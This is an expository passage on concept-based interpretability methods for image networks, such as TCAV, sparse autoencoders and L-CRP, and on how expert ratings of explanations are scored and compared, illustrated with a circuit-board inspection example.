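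For each unit, their method forms two groups of images. The positive group contains those that activate the unit to at least 80% of its highest value, and the negative group those that activate it to at most 20%. The method then links the listed objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. A program searches this hierarchy for a description that fits the positive images and not the negative ones, by logical deduction. This step is called concept induction, and the program scores a description by its coverage:

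coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that don't fit) / all images in both groups

The best description becomes the unit's name. One unit got "cross_walk", and another got the combination "footboard, chain".

Coverage can be misleading if the negative group is much larger than the positive one. Suppose 40 images activate a unit and 960 don't. A description that fits 30 of the positive images and 20 of the negative ones has a coverage of (30 + 940)/1,000 = 0.97. But a description that fits only 10 positive images and no negative ones also has a coverage of (10 + 960)/1,000 = 0.97, although it leaves out three quarters of the images that activated the unit. All 50 names that Dalal and colleagues report had a coverage of at least 0.96, but only 20 passed a later test on new images.

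Matching and naming are both automatic here, but people still have to list what each image contains. The method assumes that whatever activates the unit is on those lists. If nobody at the factory lists the lot number, the program can't propose it and will choose the best description from what is listed.

Dalal and colleagues also tried naming units with CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to match units with the 20,000 most common English words. It produced only 22 different names for the 64 units. Dalal and colleagues point out that a list of common words lacks the detail that specialised fields like medical diagnosis need. They also gave the lists of objects to the language model GPT-4 and asked what the positive images had that the negative ones didn't. This method needs no hierarchy, but nobody can trace how GPT-4 arrived at a name, whereas each step of a logical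 deduction can be inspected.

### Why units and concepts rarely pair up one to one

In tests by Dalal and colleagues, the unit labelled "building" was strongly active for 89% of new pictures of buildings, but also for 72% of the other pictures. Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. A single concept is also sometimes spread over many units. Training does not force the network to reserve a unit for each concept.

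Sharing units can even be an advantage. Suppose a network has two units for three properties of a circuit board:

| Present on the board | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| crack | 1 | 0 |
| burn mark | 0 | 1 |
| lot number | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unit A responds to cracks and lot numbers, and unit B responds to burn marks and lot numbers. Later layers can still distinguish the three properties by combining the two activations. This fails if a board has both a crack and a burn mark, because the activations are then 1 and 1, the same as for a very strong lot number. But if most properties are absent from most images, such overlaps are rare, and the network can represent more concepts than it has units. This is called *superposition*.

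Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) write in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, that nobody has settled why real networks develop polysemantic units. They mention one observation that units tend to take on more meanings during training, possibly because sharing units between concepts is efficient. They warn that explanations of such units are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. In the example, the name "crack" for unit A would be true but leave out its response to the lot number.

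A unit may also have a clear meaning but be unimportant to the network. Räuker and colleagues describe *frivolous* units, which either can be removed without harming the network or duplicate what other units do. Network Dissection and concept induction don't measure what happens after a unit becomes active, so they can't show whether the output depends on it.

### TCAV: a concept as a direction

If concepts are spread over units, it makes sense to look for combinations of units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, treat an image's activations in a layer as the coordinates of a point. In a layer with 1,000 units, each image is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the images that show a concept may all lie in roughly the same direction from the rest.

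To find the direction for "cracked joint", a user collects pictures of cracked joints and a set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures per concept in some experiments. A program then trains a linear classifier on the activations, which places a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the cracked joints.

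The method, called TCAV (testing with CAVs), next checks whether the label is sensitive to this direction. For each photograph x with the label "defective", it computes the gradient of the label's score h with respect to the layer's activations and multiplies it by the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move towards "cracked joint". The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which it is positive:

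TCAV = (photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all photographs with the label)

Suppose the layer has two units and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). For one board, the gradient is (2, −1), so S = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. For another, it is (−1, 0.5), so S = −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5. If S is positive for 90 of 100 defective boards, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of S, so 90 tiny effects give the same score as 90 large ones, and a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that cracks account for 90% of the decision.

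Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues added a control. They repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. For a meaningful concept, the scores should be similar from run to run. If the "concept" is a random collection, its direction has no stable relation to the label, and the scores should scatter around 0.5. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. An average well below 0.5 also counts as a result, because it means the concept tends to lower the label's score.

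Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown and black hair, and the CAVs for cracked and dull solder joints might also be similar. The user can then train the classifier on one concept against the other, instead of against random pictures. The resulting *relative CAV* points from dull joints towards cracked ones and leaves out much of what they have in common.

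The user supplies the concept's name and the pictures that define it, and the program finds the direction and the score. TCAV assumes that a single straight direction can represent the concept and that the pictures have nothing else in common. Other shared properties can easily affect the direction. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures closest to the executive concept showed pinstripes, perhaps because executives wear suits and ties. If all the factory's pictures of cracked joints came from the bad lot, the direction for "cracked joint" could partly represent the lot number, and a high score would not show whether the crack or the lot mattered.

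### How to get example pictures

Collecting pictures for every concept takes time, and several groups have tried to automate it. *ConEx*, by Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), uses models that connect language and images to list visual attributes for each label, such as "yellow beak" for a bird. A separate segmentation model then outlines each attribute wherever it finds it. ConEx keeps only attributes that occur often enough and together cover enough of the object. It computes the CAV for an attribute by taking the average activations of its outlined regions and subtracting the average for regions that show other attributes, instead of training a classifier. Elisha and colleagues say that this is less sensitive to unusual examples. No person has to choose or name anything, but the segmentation model must be able to recognise the attribute, which is more likely for beaks than for cracked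 solder joints.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, had too few labelled concepts when they compared three object detectors for safety-critical uses such as automated driving. They had a program search one detector's activations for recurring patterns and cut out the matching pieces of the image. They selected three patterns that corresponded to "legs", "head" and "torso", then made training pictures by pasting up to five pieces at a time onto random noise. In a factory, a noise background would also keep the lot number out of the pictures of cracks. The three detectors represented similar concepts at similar relative depths, regardless of how many layers they had. This could help engineers decide which layer to examine, a choice that TCAV leaves to the user.

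### LoCE: one vector per image

A single direction may be too simple to represent a concept, even if the pictures are good. A detector might represent a nearby car and a distant one very differently, and the average of the two representations might describe neither car. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) therefore computes a separate vector for each image, called a local concept embedding (LoCE).

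The method starts with an image in which someone has outlined a car. It looks for one weight per channel, so that the weighted sum of the feature maps reproduces the outline as closely as possible:

P = Σₖ vₖ Aₖ

Aₖ is the feature map of channel k, vₖ is its weight, and P is the reconstructed outline after enlargement. A program adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between P and the real outline, counting the object's pixels more heavily if the object is small. The resulting list of weights is the LoCE. An earlier method, Net2Vec, fits a single list to all images at once. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade found that with as few as 50 to 100 images, smaller variants of a concept disappear in the average.

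With one vector per image, each concept's vectors form a cloud of points. In several networks, the cloud for "car" separated into near, middle-distance and distant cars, although all were labelled just "car". In one layer of the detector DETR, the clouds for "car", "bus" and "truck" overlapped. To measure this overlap, the method groups similar vectors into clusters and computes each cluster's purity, the share of its vectors that belong to its most common concept. A cluster of 30 trucks, 15 cars and 5 buses has a purity of 30/50 = 0.6.

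An overlap can come from the labels rather than the detector. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade noticed that labelling errors were a prominent source of confusion. If the same vehicle has one outline labelled "car" and another labelled "truck", the two vectors will be almost identical. If inspectors disagree about which joints are cracked and which are just dull, the two clouds will overlap even if the detector separates the joints well.

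LoCE computes the vectors and clusters automatically. The names of the main concepts come from the labelled outlines, but a person has to look at the images in a cluster to see that it contains, say, distant cars. LoCE relies on the assumption that examples of the same concept activate similar channels. Because each vector separates an object from the background of one particular image, it also depends on that background, so a cat on a sofa may get a different vector from a cat next to a dog. Small objects also cause failures, because the method shrinks outlines to 100 × 100 pixels to save time. The outline of a very small object, and potentially of a hairline crack, can vanish.

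### Sparse autoencoders: features without a list

The methods so far begin with concepts that somebody has chosen or labelled, except where a program searches for recurring patterns. A sparse autoencoder takes this search much further. It is a second network that learns to represent the activations of the network being explained as a combination of a few features from a large set.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a classifier that assigns aircraft to 70 families with an accuracy of 92%. The classifier's last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells and 768 channels, so each image gives 49 vectors of 768 numbers. The autoencoder's encoder turns such a vector x into 8,192 features z, and its decoder turns the features back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

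z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise this loss:

loss = mean squared error between x̂ and x + 0.01 × mean of |z|

The first term penalises lost information and the second penalises active features, so together they favour an accurate description that uses few features. Sharma's autoencoder preserved 99.8% of the variation in the activations of new images.

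In the two-unit network from earlier, this can separate concepts that share units. Suppose the autoencoder has learned a feature for each row of the table: "crack" with the activations (1, 0), "burn mark" with (0, 1), and "lot number" with (0.7, 0.7). A board that shows only a lot number gives (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder could write this as 0.7 × crack + 0.7 × burn mark, whose feature values add up to 1.4, or as 1 × lot number, whose feature value is 1. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the correct one, lot number, has the lower penalty on active features.

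But the same penalty can favour the wrong answer. If a board has both a crack and a burn mark, its activations are (1, 1). The correct description adds up to 2, while 1.43 × lot number gives the same activations with a total of only 1.43. The method therefore depends on the assumption that only a few concepts are present at a time and that they combine by addition. The engineer also has to choose the number of features and the strength of the penalty.

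The features come without names. For each one, Sharma ranked the image patches by how strongly they activated it and examined the top 50. Some features had an obvious theme, such as the windows of business jets or the struts between the wings of biplanes. Others were still mixed, such as one that responded to the landing gear of a single aircraft family and to various areas around its engines and fuselage. Another responded mainly to flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism, which someone who doesn't know aircraft would have trouble naming. The engineer who runs the autoencoder on circuit boards may likewise need an inspector to say what the patches have in common. Each patch is one cell of a 7 × 7 grid, so it may contain several things that could have activated the feature.

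### Selecting a subnetwork

A label usually depends on many units or features, so an explanation may have to cover a whole subnetwork. Räuker and colleagues describe several ways to find one. One way is to learn a mask, where a program tries to switch off as many of the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) as possible while preserving its performance on chosen images. If those images are photographs of cracked joints, the remaining weights form a subnetwork for cracked joints. That name comes from the user's choice of images, so if every photograph also shows the same lot number, the subnetwork may specialise in reading the lot number instead.

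Pruning removes weights from the entire network without singling out one task. In some cases, it can remove almost 99% of them with little or no loss of accuracy. The remaining connections are easier to trace, but Räuker and colleagues cite a study that found pruning didn't make single units more interpretable. Using the pruned network to explain the original also assumes that both do the job in the same way, which accuracy alone can't establish.

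Another option is to leave the network unchanged and calculate how much each part contributed to one output. L-CRP does this for object detectors and for segmentation networks, which label every pixel.

### L-CRP: the concepts behind one box

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues developed L-CRP because heatmaps for segmentation and object detection networks often look like the output they are supposed to explain (*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*). If a network outlines a horse and the heatmap highlights the horse, the user learns little. In one example, the network had used part of a hurdle to outline a horse, and L-CRP traced this to a channel that responded to vertical bars.

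The method is based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score for a label backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance R among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions z:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) × Rⱼ

If a unit has a relevance of 6, and two earlier units contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. For one box from a detector, the calculation starts with that box's label score and sets all other outputs to zero. For a segmentation network, it can start with all pixels that have the label, or with a smaller region such as the wheels of a bus. L-CRP explains only the label, whereas D-RISE also takes the box's position into account.

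The method adds up the relevance at all locations in a channel to get that channel's contribution to the decision. To show which parts of the image account for that contribution, it blocks all the other channels in that layer and continues the calculation down to the pixels. This produces a ranked list of channels, each with its own heatmap. The viewer works out what a channel means from pictures in which it was especially relevant.

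Relevance is better than activation for identifying the channels that affect a prediction. In a picture of a horse with a rider, a channel that responds to people may be highly active without affecting the label "horse". The activation that Network Dissection measures is the same whichever object is being explained, but relevance depends on the chosen box. When Dreyer and colleagues switched off the channels of a segmentation network in order of relevance, the scores fell faster than when they did so in order of activation.

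L-CRP ranks the channels automatically, but the viewer has to name them. It also treats each channel as a separate concept, although polysemantic channels encode several. Dreyer and colleagues chose to work with single channels because this gives the finest detail, and they note that the method could also work with directions.

### Visual Concept Connectome: linking concepts across layers

A list of concepts for one layer doesn't show how the network built them. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis draw a graph whose nodes are concepts from several layers and whose connections show how those concepts influence each other.

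The method begins with images of one label, such as "tow truck". For each layer, a program divides the images into regions with similar activations. It then feeds each region through the network again with everything else blacked out, and groups regions that produce similar activations. Each group becomes a concept. The method requires no concept labels, but it assumes that a partly blacked-out image still activates the network normally. Heatmap methods that mask the image share this weakness.

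Kowal and colleagues adapt TCAV to weight a connection. They compute a CAV for the earlier concept. For each region that belongs to the later concept, they then test whether a small step along the CAV would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the later concept. The weight is the share of regions for which this is true, so 34 out of 40 regions would give a weight of 0.85. Like TCAV, this measures how consistent an influence is, but not how large.

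In the classifier VGG16, the graph for "tow truck" contained a group of wheels and a group of asphalt patches that both fed into a group showing wheels on a road. The final layer had one group for the trucks and one for their surroundings, including roads, trees and the cars being towed. Kowal and colleagues also examined an image of a tricycle that another classifier had labelled "rickshaw". Its wheels and handlebars matched concepts from the tricycle graph, but from the second of the four layers onwards, its folding hood matched concepts from the rickshaw graph.

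People chose the names "wheel" and "asphalt" by looking at the regions in each group. A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute, but one with every layer takes 36 hours.

### The residual replacement model: circuits of features

Grouping regions still assigns each region to a single concept, even if the network represents several there. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues instead used the features of sparse autoencoders as nodes. They trained an autoencoder at each layer on the residual stream, the contents of the tokens as they build up from layer to layer, and connected the features of neighbouring layers.

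The weight of a connection from feature u to feature d is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where m is the label's score relative to the average of all labels, and u′ is the feature's median activation over many images. Suppose u is 3 in this image and its median is 1. If raising u by 1 raises d by 0.5, and raising d by 1 raises the label's score by 0.4, the weight is 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.4. Unlike a weight in the Visual Concept Connectome, this number estimates the size of the effect, and it applies to a single image. It relies on gradients, so it is an approximation.

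A program then works backwards to select the subnetwork, or circuit. It picks the few most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that connect most strongly to those, and so on down to the first layer. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit began with features for green, followed by features for round shapes in the middle layers and one for Granny Smiths near the end. For "freight car", the circuit combined features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars but doesn't make something a freight car, much like the lot number on a defective board.

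Kim, Kim and colleagues also measured how much of the label's score remained when they kept only the selected parts. In one vision transformer, circuits of autoencoder features preserved 94% of the score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 61% for circuits of ordinary units and 30% for random sets of features. This fits the idea that a few autoencoder features can describe what is otherwise spread over many units.

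The circuit is found automatically, but naming its features took a lot of manual work. People examined about 6,600 features from three networks and described each one after looking at the images and patches that activated it most. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to name because many stood for something abstract, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. An inspector who found such a feature in the circuit for "defective" would have no obvious way to tell whether it was a good reason to reject the board. The method also averages each feature over all patches of the image, so a circuit shows that graffiti mattered but not where it was, and it leaves out the details of how attention moves information between patches.

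## How is expert judgement turned into a score?

Researchers need to turn many opinions like an inspector's "yes, that looks right" into numbers before they can compare explanation methods, but they often don't try. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three supported the method only with individual examples, and one in five tested it with users. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of heatmap methods for three-dimensional scans, only 4 of 32 studies scored the explanations numerically.

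### Which property the score measures

Nauta and colleagues argue that an explanation has no single quality to measure. They list twelve properties, which they call Co-12 because all the names begin with "co":

| Group | Property | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Is the explanation faithful to the network? |
| | Completeness | How much of the network's behaviour does it cover? |
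| | Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| | Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| | Contrastivity | Does it distinguish this label from others? |
| | Covariate complexity | Can people understand the features it uses? |
| Presentation | Compactness | How large is it? |
| | Composition | How does it present and organise its content? |
| | Confidence | Does it state how certain the network or the explanation is? |
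| User | Context | Does it suit the user's needs and expertise? |
| | Coherence | Does it agree with what people already know? |
| | Controllability | Can the user influence it? |

Coherence is another name for plausibility, and it is the property that an expert's approval measures most directly. Correctness needs a separate test.

People can help measure other properties through different tasks. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, suggest tests for networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned example patches. Comparing explanations with annotated data measures coherence. Asking people to predict the network's output from the explanation measures one kind of completeness. To test whether a set of patches shows a single understandable thing, a researcher can add a patch from elsewhere and ask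 people to spot it.

### Drawing, rating, choosing and naming

If experts draw the important regions before they see any explanation, the heatmap can't influence them. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists outline the signs of disease in each X-ray. Such outlines are slow and expensive to make, but researchers can reuse them to test any number of heatmap methods. Comparing a heatmap with the outlines measures how well it matches the experts' regions, but not whether an expert would accept it. For example, an inspector who outlined only the crack in a joint might accept a heatmap that highlights the whole joint.

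A drawn reference can also be wrong. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) asked 33 people, most of whom had only basic knowledge of art history, to mark objects and figures in paintings. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, they often marked other mourners as the Virgin Mary. A heatmap that highlighted only Mary would lose points when scored against those marks.

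Rating is quicker. In *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), three radiologists rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the model's prediction and how clear and clinically meaningful the explanation was. Only the second rating is about the explanation, since a radiologist can trust a prediction because the tumour is obvious.

A heatmap's score can depend on which question the experts are asked. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three blood pathologists gave Grad-CAM heatmaps an average of 4.3 out of 5 for focusing on relevant parts of the cell, but only 3.6 for providing enough information for a diagnosis. *LLEXICORP* (2025) asked separately whether the example images shared a visual pattern, whether the highlighted areas showed it, whether its presence made sense and whether the explanation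 was useful. Only 61% of answers agreed that the highlighted areas showed the pattern. When participants accepted both the pattern and the areas, 89% of answers called the explanation useful. A single overall rating would not have shown that location was the weak point.

Ratings have no right answer, so they can't show whether an expert is being too generous. If experts choose between explanations instead, their answers can sometimes be marked right or wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) showed people a photograph with four explanations, each for a different possible label, and asked which one belonged to the correct label. Guessing would give 25%, so a score reliably above that shows that the explanations contain some usable information. Experts can similarly choose between a real explanation and a control, such as a heatmap from another network.

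Researchers can score a unit by testing whether people can work out what the images that strongly activate it have in common. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) showed participants nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images activated it more. It collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defines the score as the percentage of participants who pick the correct image. If 16 of 20 inspectors chose correctly for a unit in the circuit-board classifier, it would score 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. That would show that the inspectors can recognise the pattern, even if they can't put it into words or would each call it something different.

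Experts' answers are easier to compare when they choose from a fixed list of names. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists looked at images generated from a network's internal representations and assigned each one a cancer type or "???". The study excluded "???" answers when calculating agreement between pairs of pathologists, which can make agreement look higher than it is. For example, if two pathologists both name a cancer type for only 60 of 100 images and agree on 54 of those, their agreement is 90%, even though they named the same type for only 54% of all the images.

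### From two shapes to a number

After experts have drawn their regions, a program needs to compare them with the heatmap. It usually starts by applying a cut-off, so that each pixel is either in the highlighted region S or outside it. If G is the experts' region, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, calculate three scores:

IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

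saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Intersection over union (IoU) is high only if the heatmap and the experts' region nearly coincide. Ground truth coverage is the share of the experts' region that the heatmap covers, and saliency coverage is the share of the heatmap that lies in the experts' region.

The *hit rate* is the share of images in which the heatmap's hottest pixel lies inside the experts' region. It uses only that pixel, so it needs no cut-off. This test is also called the pointing game.

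Suppose an inspector outlines a defect of 10 × 10 pixels. The table compares three possible heatmap regions, each with its hottest pixel in the middle:

| Highlighted region | Shared pixels | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage | Hottest pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40, centred on the defect | 100 | 100/1,600 = 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 | hit |
| 5 × 5, inside the defect | 25 | 25/100 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | hit |
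| 10 × 10, six pixels to the right | 40 | 40/160 = 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | miss |

The large blob is a hit and covers the entire defect, but its IoU is only 0.0625. A blob of this size could not have a higher IoU in any other position, so the low score is due to its coarseness. The shifted square has an IoU four times as high but is a miss. Hit and IoU results also conflict on real images. Saporta and colleagues show an X-ray where the heatmap is a hit with an IoU of 0.078, and another where two outlines have an IoU of 0.682 but the chosen point is a miss.

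Boggust and colleagues sort images into eight patterns based on their coverage scores and whether the network's label was correct. If ground truth coverage is high and saliency coverage is low, the heatmap includes the object and its surroundings. In one such image, a man sat at a desk with a chihuahua on his lap, and the network labelled the photograph "laptop". If saliency coverage is high and ground truth coverage is low, the heatmap shows only part of the object, such as a dog's face. These patterns describe the network's behaviour only if the heatmap is faithful, which Boggust and colleagues treat as a separate issue.

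The choice of cut-off can change which method scores highest. Saporta and colleagues used an automatic rule that separates bright from dark pixels as cleanly as possible, then checked that a cut-off tuned for high IoU gave similar findings. Schneider searched for the cut-off that gave each method its best result. This compares the methods fairly, but a factory without outlines to tune with couldn't expect to do as well.

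The success rate also depends on the pass mark and the size of the object. In one of Schneider's two collections of paintings, the best method's boxes reached an IoU of at least 0.3 for 52% of objects, but at least 0.5 for only 30%. At the lower mark, the method succeeded with 75% of large objects and 21% of small ones. Two studies could therefore report very different success rates for the same method because one had larger defects.

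*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) includes a measure that avoids the cut-off by calculating what share of the heatmap's total value falls inside the experts' region. If all the values add up to 50 and those inside the region add up to 20, the score is 0.4. A uniform heatmap would also score 0.4 if the region filled 40% of the image, so the score means little without the region's size. Another of the paper's measures records only whether the heatmap highlights any relevant part of the region, so a heatmap that highlights a large enough area will always pass.

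None of these scores can replace asking people. Kim, Meister and colleagues found that the IoU and pointing-game scores of Grad-CAM heatmaps had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the network's predictions.

### When two experts disagree

Suppose two inspectors each accept or reject the same 100 explanations:

| | Second accepts | Second rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accepts | 55 | 15 | 70 |
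| First rejects | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 25 = 80 explanations. But they would agree on many even if neither looked at the images. If the first accepted 70% at random and the second 60%, they would both accept 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% and both reject 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so they would agree 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually use:

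κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa depends heavily on how often the experts accept. If each inspector accepted 90 of 100 explanations, and 85 of those were the same, they would agree on 90 of the 100. But they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa would fall to 0.44 even though they agree more often than before. Studies should therefore report the full table as well as kappa.

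Readers also need to know whose verdicts the formula compares. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, three pathologists judged whether each of 100 heatmaps was consistent with the structures they would use themselves. On average, they accepted 86%. The study also gives a kappa of 0.79 between the experts and the model, but a heatmap contains no verdict to compare with theirs. If the model counted as accepting all 100, chance agreement would equal observed agreement and kappa would be 0. The 0.79 must come from some other comparison, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which.

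Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two experts, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when some answers are missing. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Schneider asked participants to rank seven heatmaps for each object. W was 0.83 for the flowers in a painting by Monet and 0.71 for a snake, but low for the label "lustful", which has no obvious location.

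High agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right. For "left foot" in a painting of Oedipus and the Sphinx, W was 0.62, yet the painting contains three left feet and most people seem to have marked only the most prominent one.

Experts may also disagree about the label rather than the explanation. In *Finding Holes*, nine pathologists looked for one growth pattern on 88 slides of prostate tissue. Each pathologist's average kappa with the others ranged from 0.35 to 0.62. Experts who differ this much over whether a pattern is present are unlikely to agree on where a heatmap should show it. The journal version of the study with generated images, *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, also found that pathologists' answers varied more for cancers that look alike.

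### Why a second panel sets the ceiling

Experts don't draw identical outlines, so a heatmap can't fairly be expected to reach an IoU of 1. Saporta and colleagues had a separate group of three radiologists outline the same diseases, then scored these outlines against the first panel's, as they had done with the heatmaps. For the hit rate, these radiologists also picked the single most representative point. If a second panel of trained people in a factory averaged an IoU of 0.5 and the heatmaps averaged 0.3, the heatmaps would reach 60% of the panel's score.

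The experts who set the ceiling must be different from those whose outlines went into the reference, because otherwise they would partly be scored against themselves. They also need the same information as the network, or the comparison has to allow for the difference. In the X-ray study, the second panel knew which diseases were present, but the heatmaps depended on the network's own predictions. Saporta and colleagues therefore made the main comparison only on X-rays where the network had found the disease.

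The ceiling also depends on what people have to mark. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, radiologists drew boxes around the heart and lungs, and the average IoU between pairs of radiologists was about 0.92. Large organs with clear edges are easy to box consistently. Two inspectors who outline the same hairline crack could have a much lower IoU if one draws it slightly thicker. *MedicalPatchNet*, a more recent chest X-ray classifier that produces its own heatmaps, still uses the hit rate and compares it with a radiologist benchmark.

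### Why 150 ratings can be worth 25

The three blood pathologists in the white blood cell study rated 50 heatmaps each, and no two rated the same one. This covered as many cells as possible, but it made kappa impossible to calculate. If one pathologist gave lower scores, nobody could tell whether that person was stricter or had received worse heatmaps.

The 150 ratings are also not 150 independent pieces of evidence. A lenient pathologist raises 50 ratings at once. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula, where N is the number of ratings, m is the number per person, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people:

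effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ were 0.1, the 150 ratings would carry about as much information as 150 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 25 independent ones. Showing the same three pathologists more heatmaps could never raise this number above 3/0.1 = 30, and only adding pathologists could raise that limit.

Kim, Meister and colleagues deal with this by calculating one score per participant and testing whether the average score differs from chance. With 50 participants, the analysis has 50 data points, however many images each person saw. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) analysed 94,582 judgements from 631 people using hierarchical regression, which can account for several answers from the same person.

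Expert studies rarely have that many participants. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median number of clinicians was 10. The review rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because it gave that rating to every study with fewer than 10 clinicians. Companies may have even fewer suitable experts.

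### Control explanations

Even a large panel could approve of heatmaps that have nothing to do with the network. Nauta and colleagues cite research showing that some heatmaps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image. Viewers may then mistake an object's edges for the reason the network gave it that label.

A study can test for this by mixing in control explanations without telling the experts. These might be random maps, edge-detector maps, or heatmaps for a copy of the network with random weights. If inspectors accept 80 of 100 real heatmaps but also 70 of 100 edge maps, the 80% is much weaker evidence that the real heatmaps are good.

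Another possible control is a network trained on shuffled labels, which can't have learned the real connection between images and labels. *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* used this idea for a model that reads clinical reports. An automated comparison of the real model's importance maps with those of a model trained on shuffled survival times found an average similarity of 0.58, where 1 would mean the maps were proportional. A model trained on shuffled labels could also supply control explanations for a panel of experts.

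Automatic measures need controls as well. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested heatmaps by keeping only the highest-ranked parts of a chest X-ray and tracking the network's score. Grad-CAM got 0.594, which was worse than the 0.683 for a random mask.

A study that measures what people can do with explanations should compare people who get real explanations with people who get none and people who get uninformative ones. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used this design with 1,150 participants, who learned to predict a classifier's decisions. The uninformative explanation was a map of visually striking regions, made without reference to the classifier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same design, explains that this group is needed because any explanation might simply make people pay more attention. Participants who saw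 the uninformative maps made worse predictions than those who saw no explanation. Nobody saw explanations during the final test, because they could have given away the label. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) also used uninformative, or "placebic", explanations in a study of decisions about social security filings.

Experts who see the predicted label may judge the label instead of the explanation. Kim, Meister and colleagues therefore hid the names of the predicted labels and used bird species that most participants wouldn't recognise. In a version with everyday objects, showing people the correct label made them slightly worse at the task, perhaps because they then favoured heatmaps that fell neatly on the object.

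It is hard to keep an expert's own knowledge out of the test. An inspector can see that a joint is cracked without being shown a label, and will pick the heatmap that marks the crack. One solution is to ask which label the network gave, instead of which label is correct, and to include images that the network got wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues asked both questions when they tested Grad-CAM.

Including wrong predictions also tests whether people accept everything. With Grad-CAM heatmaps for the bird classifier, participants believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. If the study had used only correct predictions, the 72% might have looked like a success. Ud Din and colleagues found that only 6 of the 51 studies they reviewed explicitly tested safety, for example by deliberately including misclassified cases.

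### Asking the expert the same question as the heatmap

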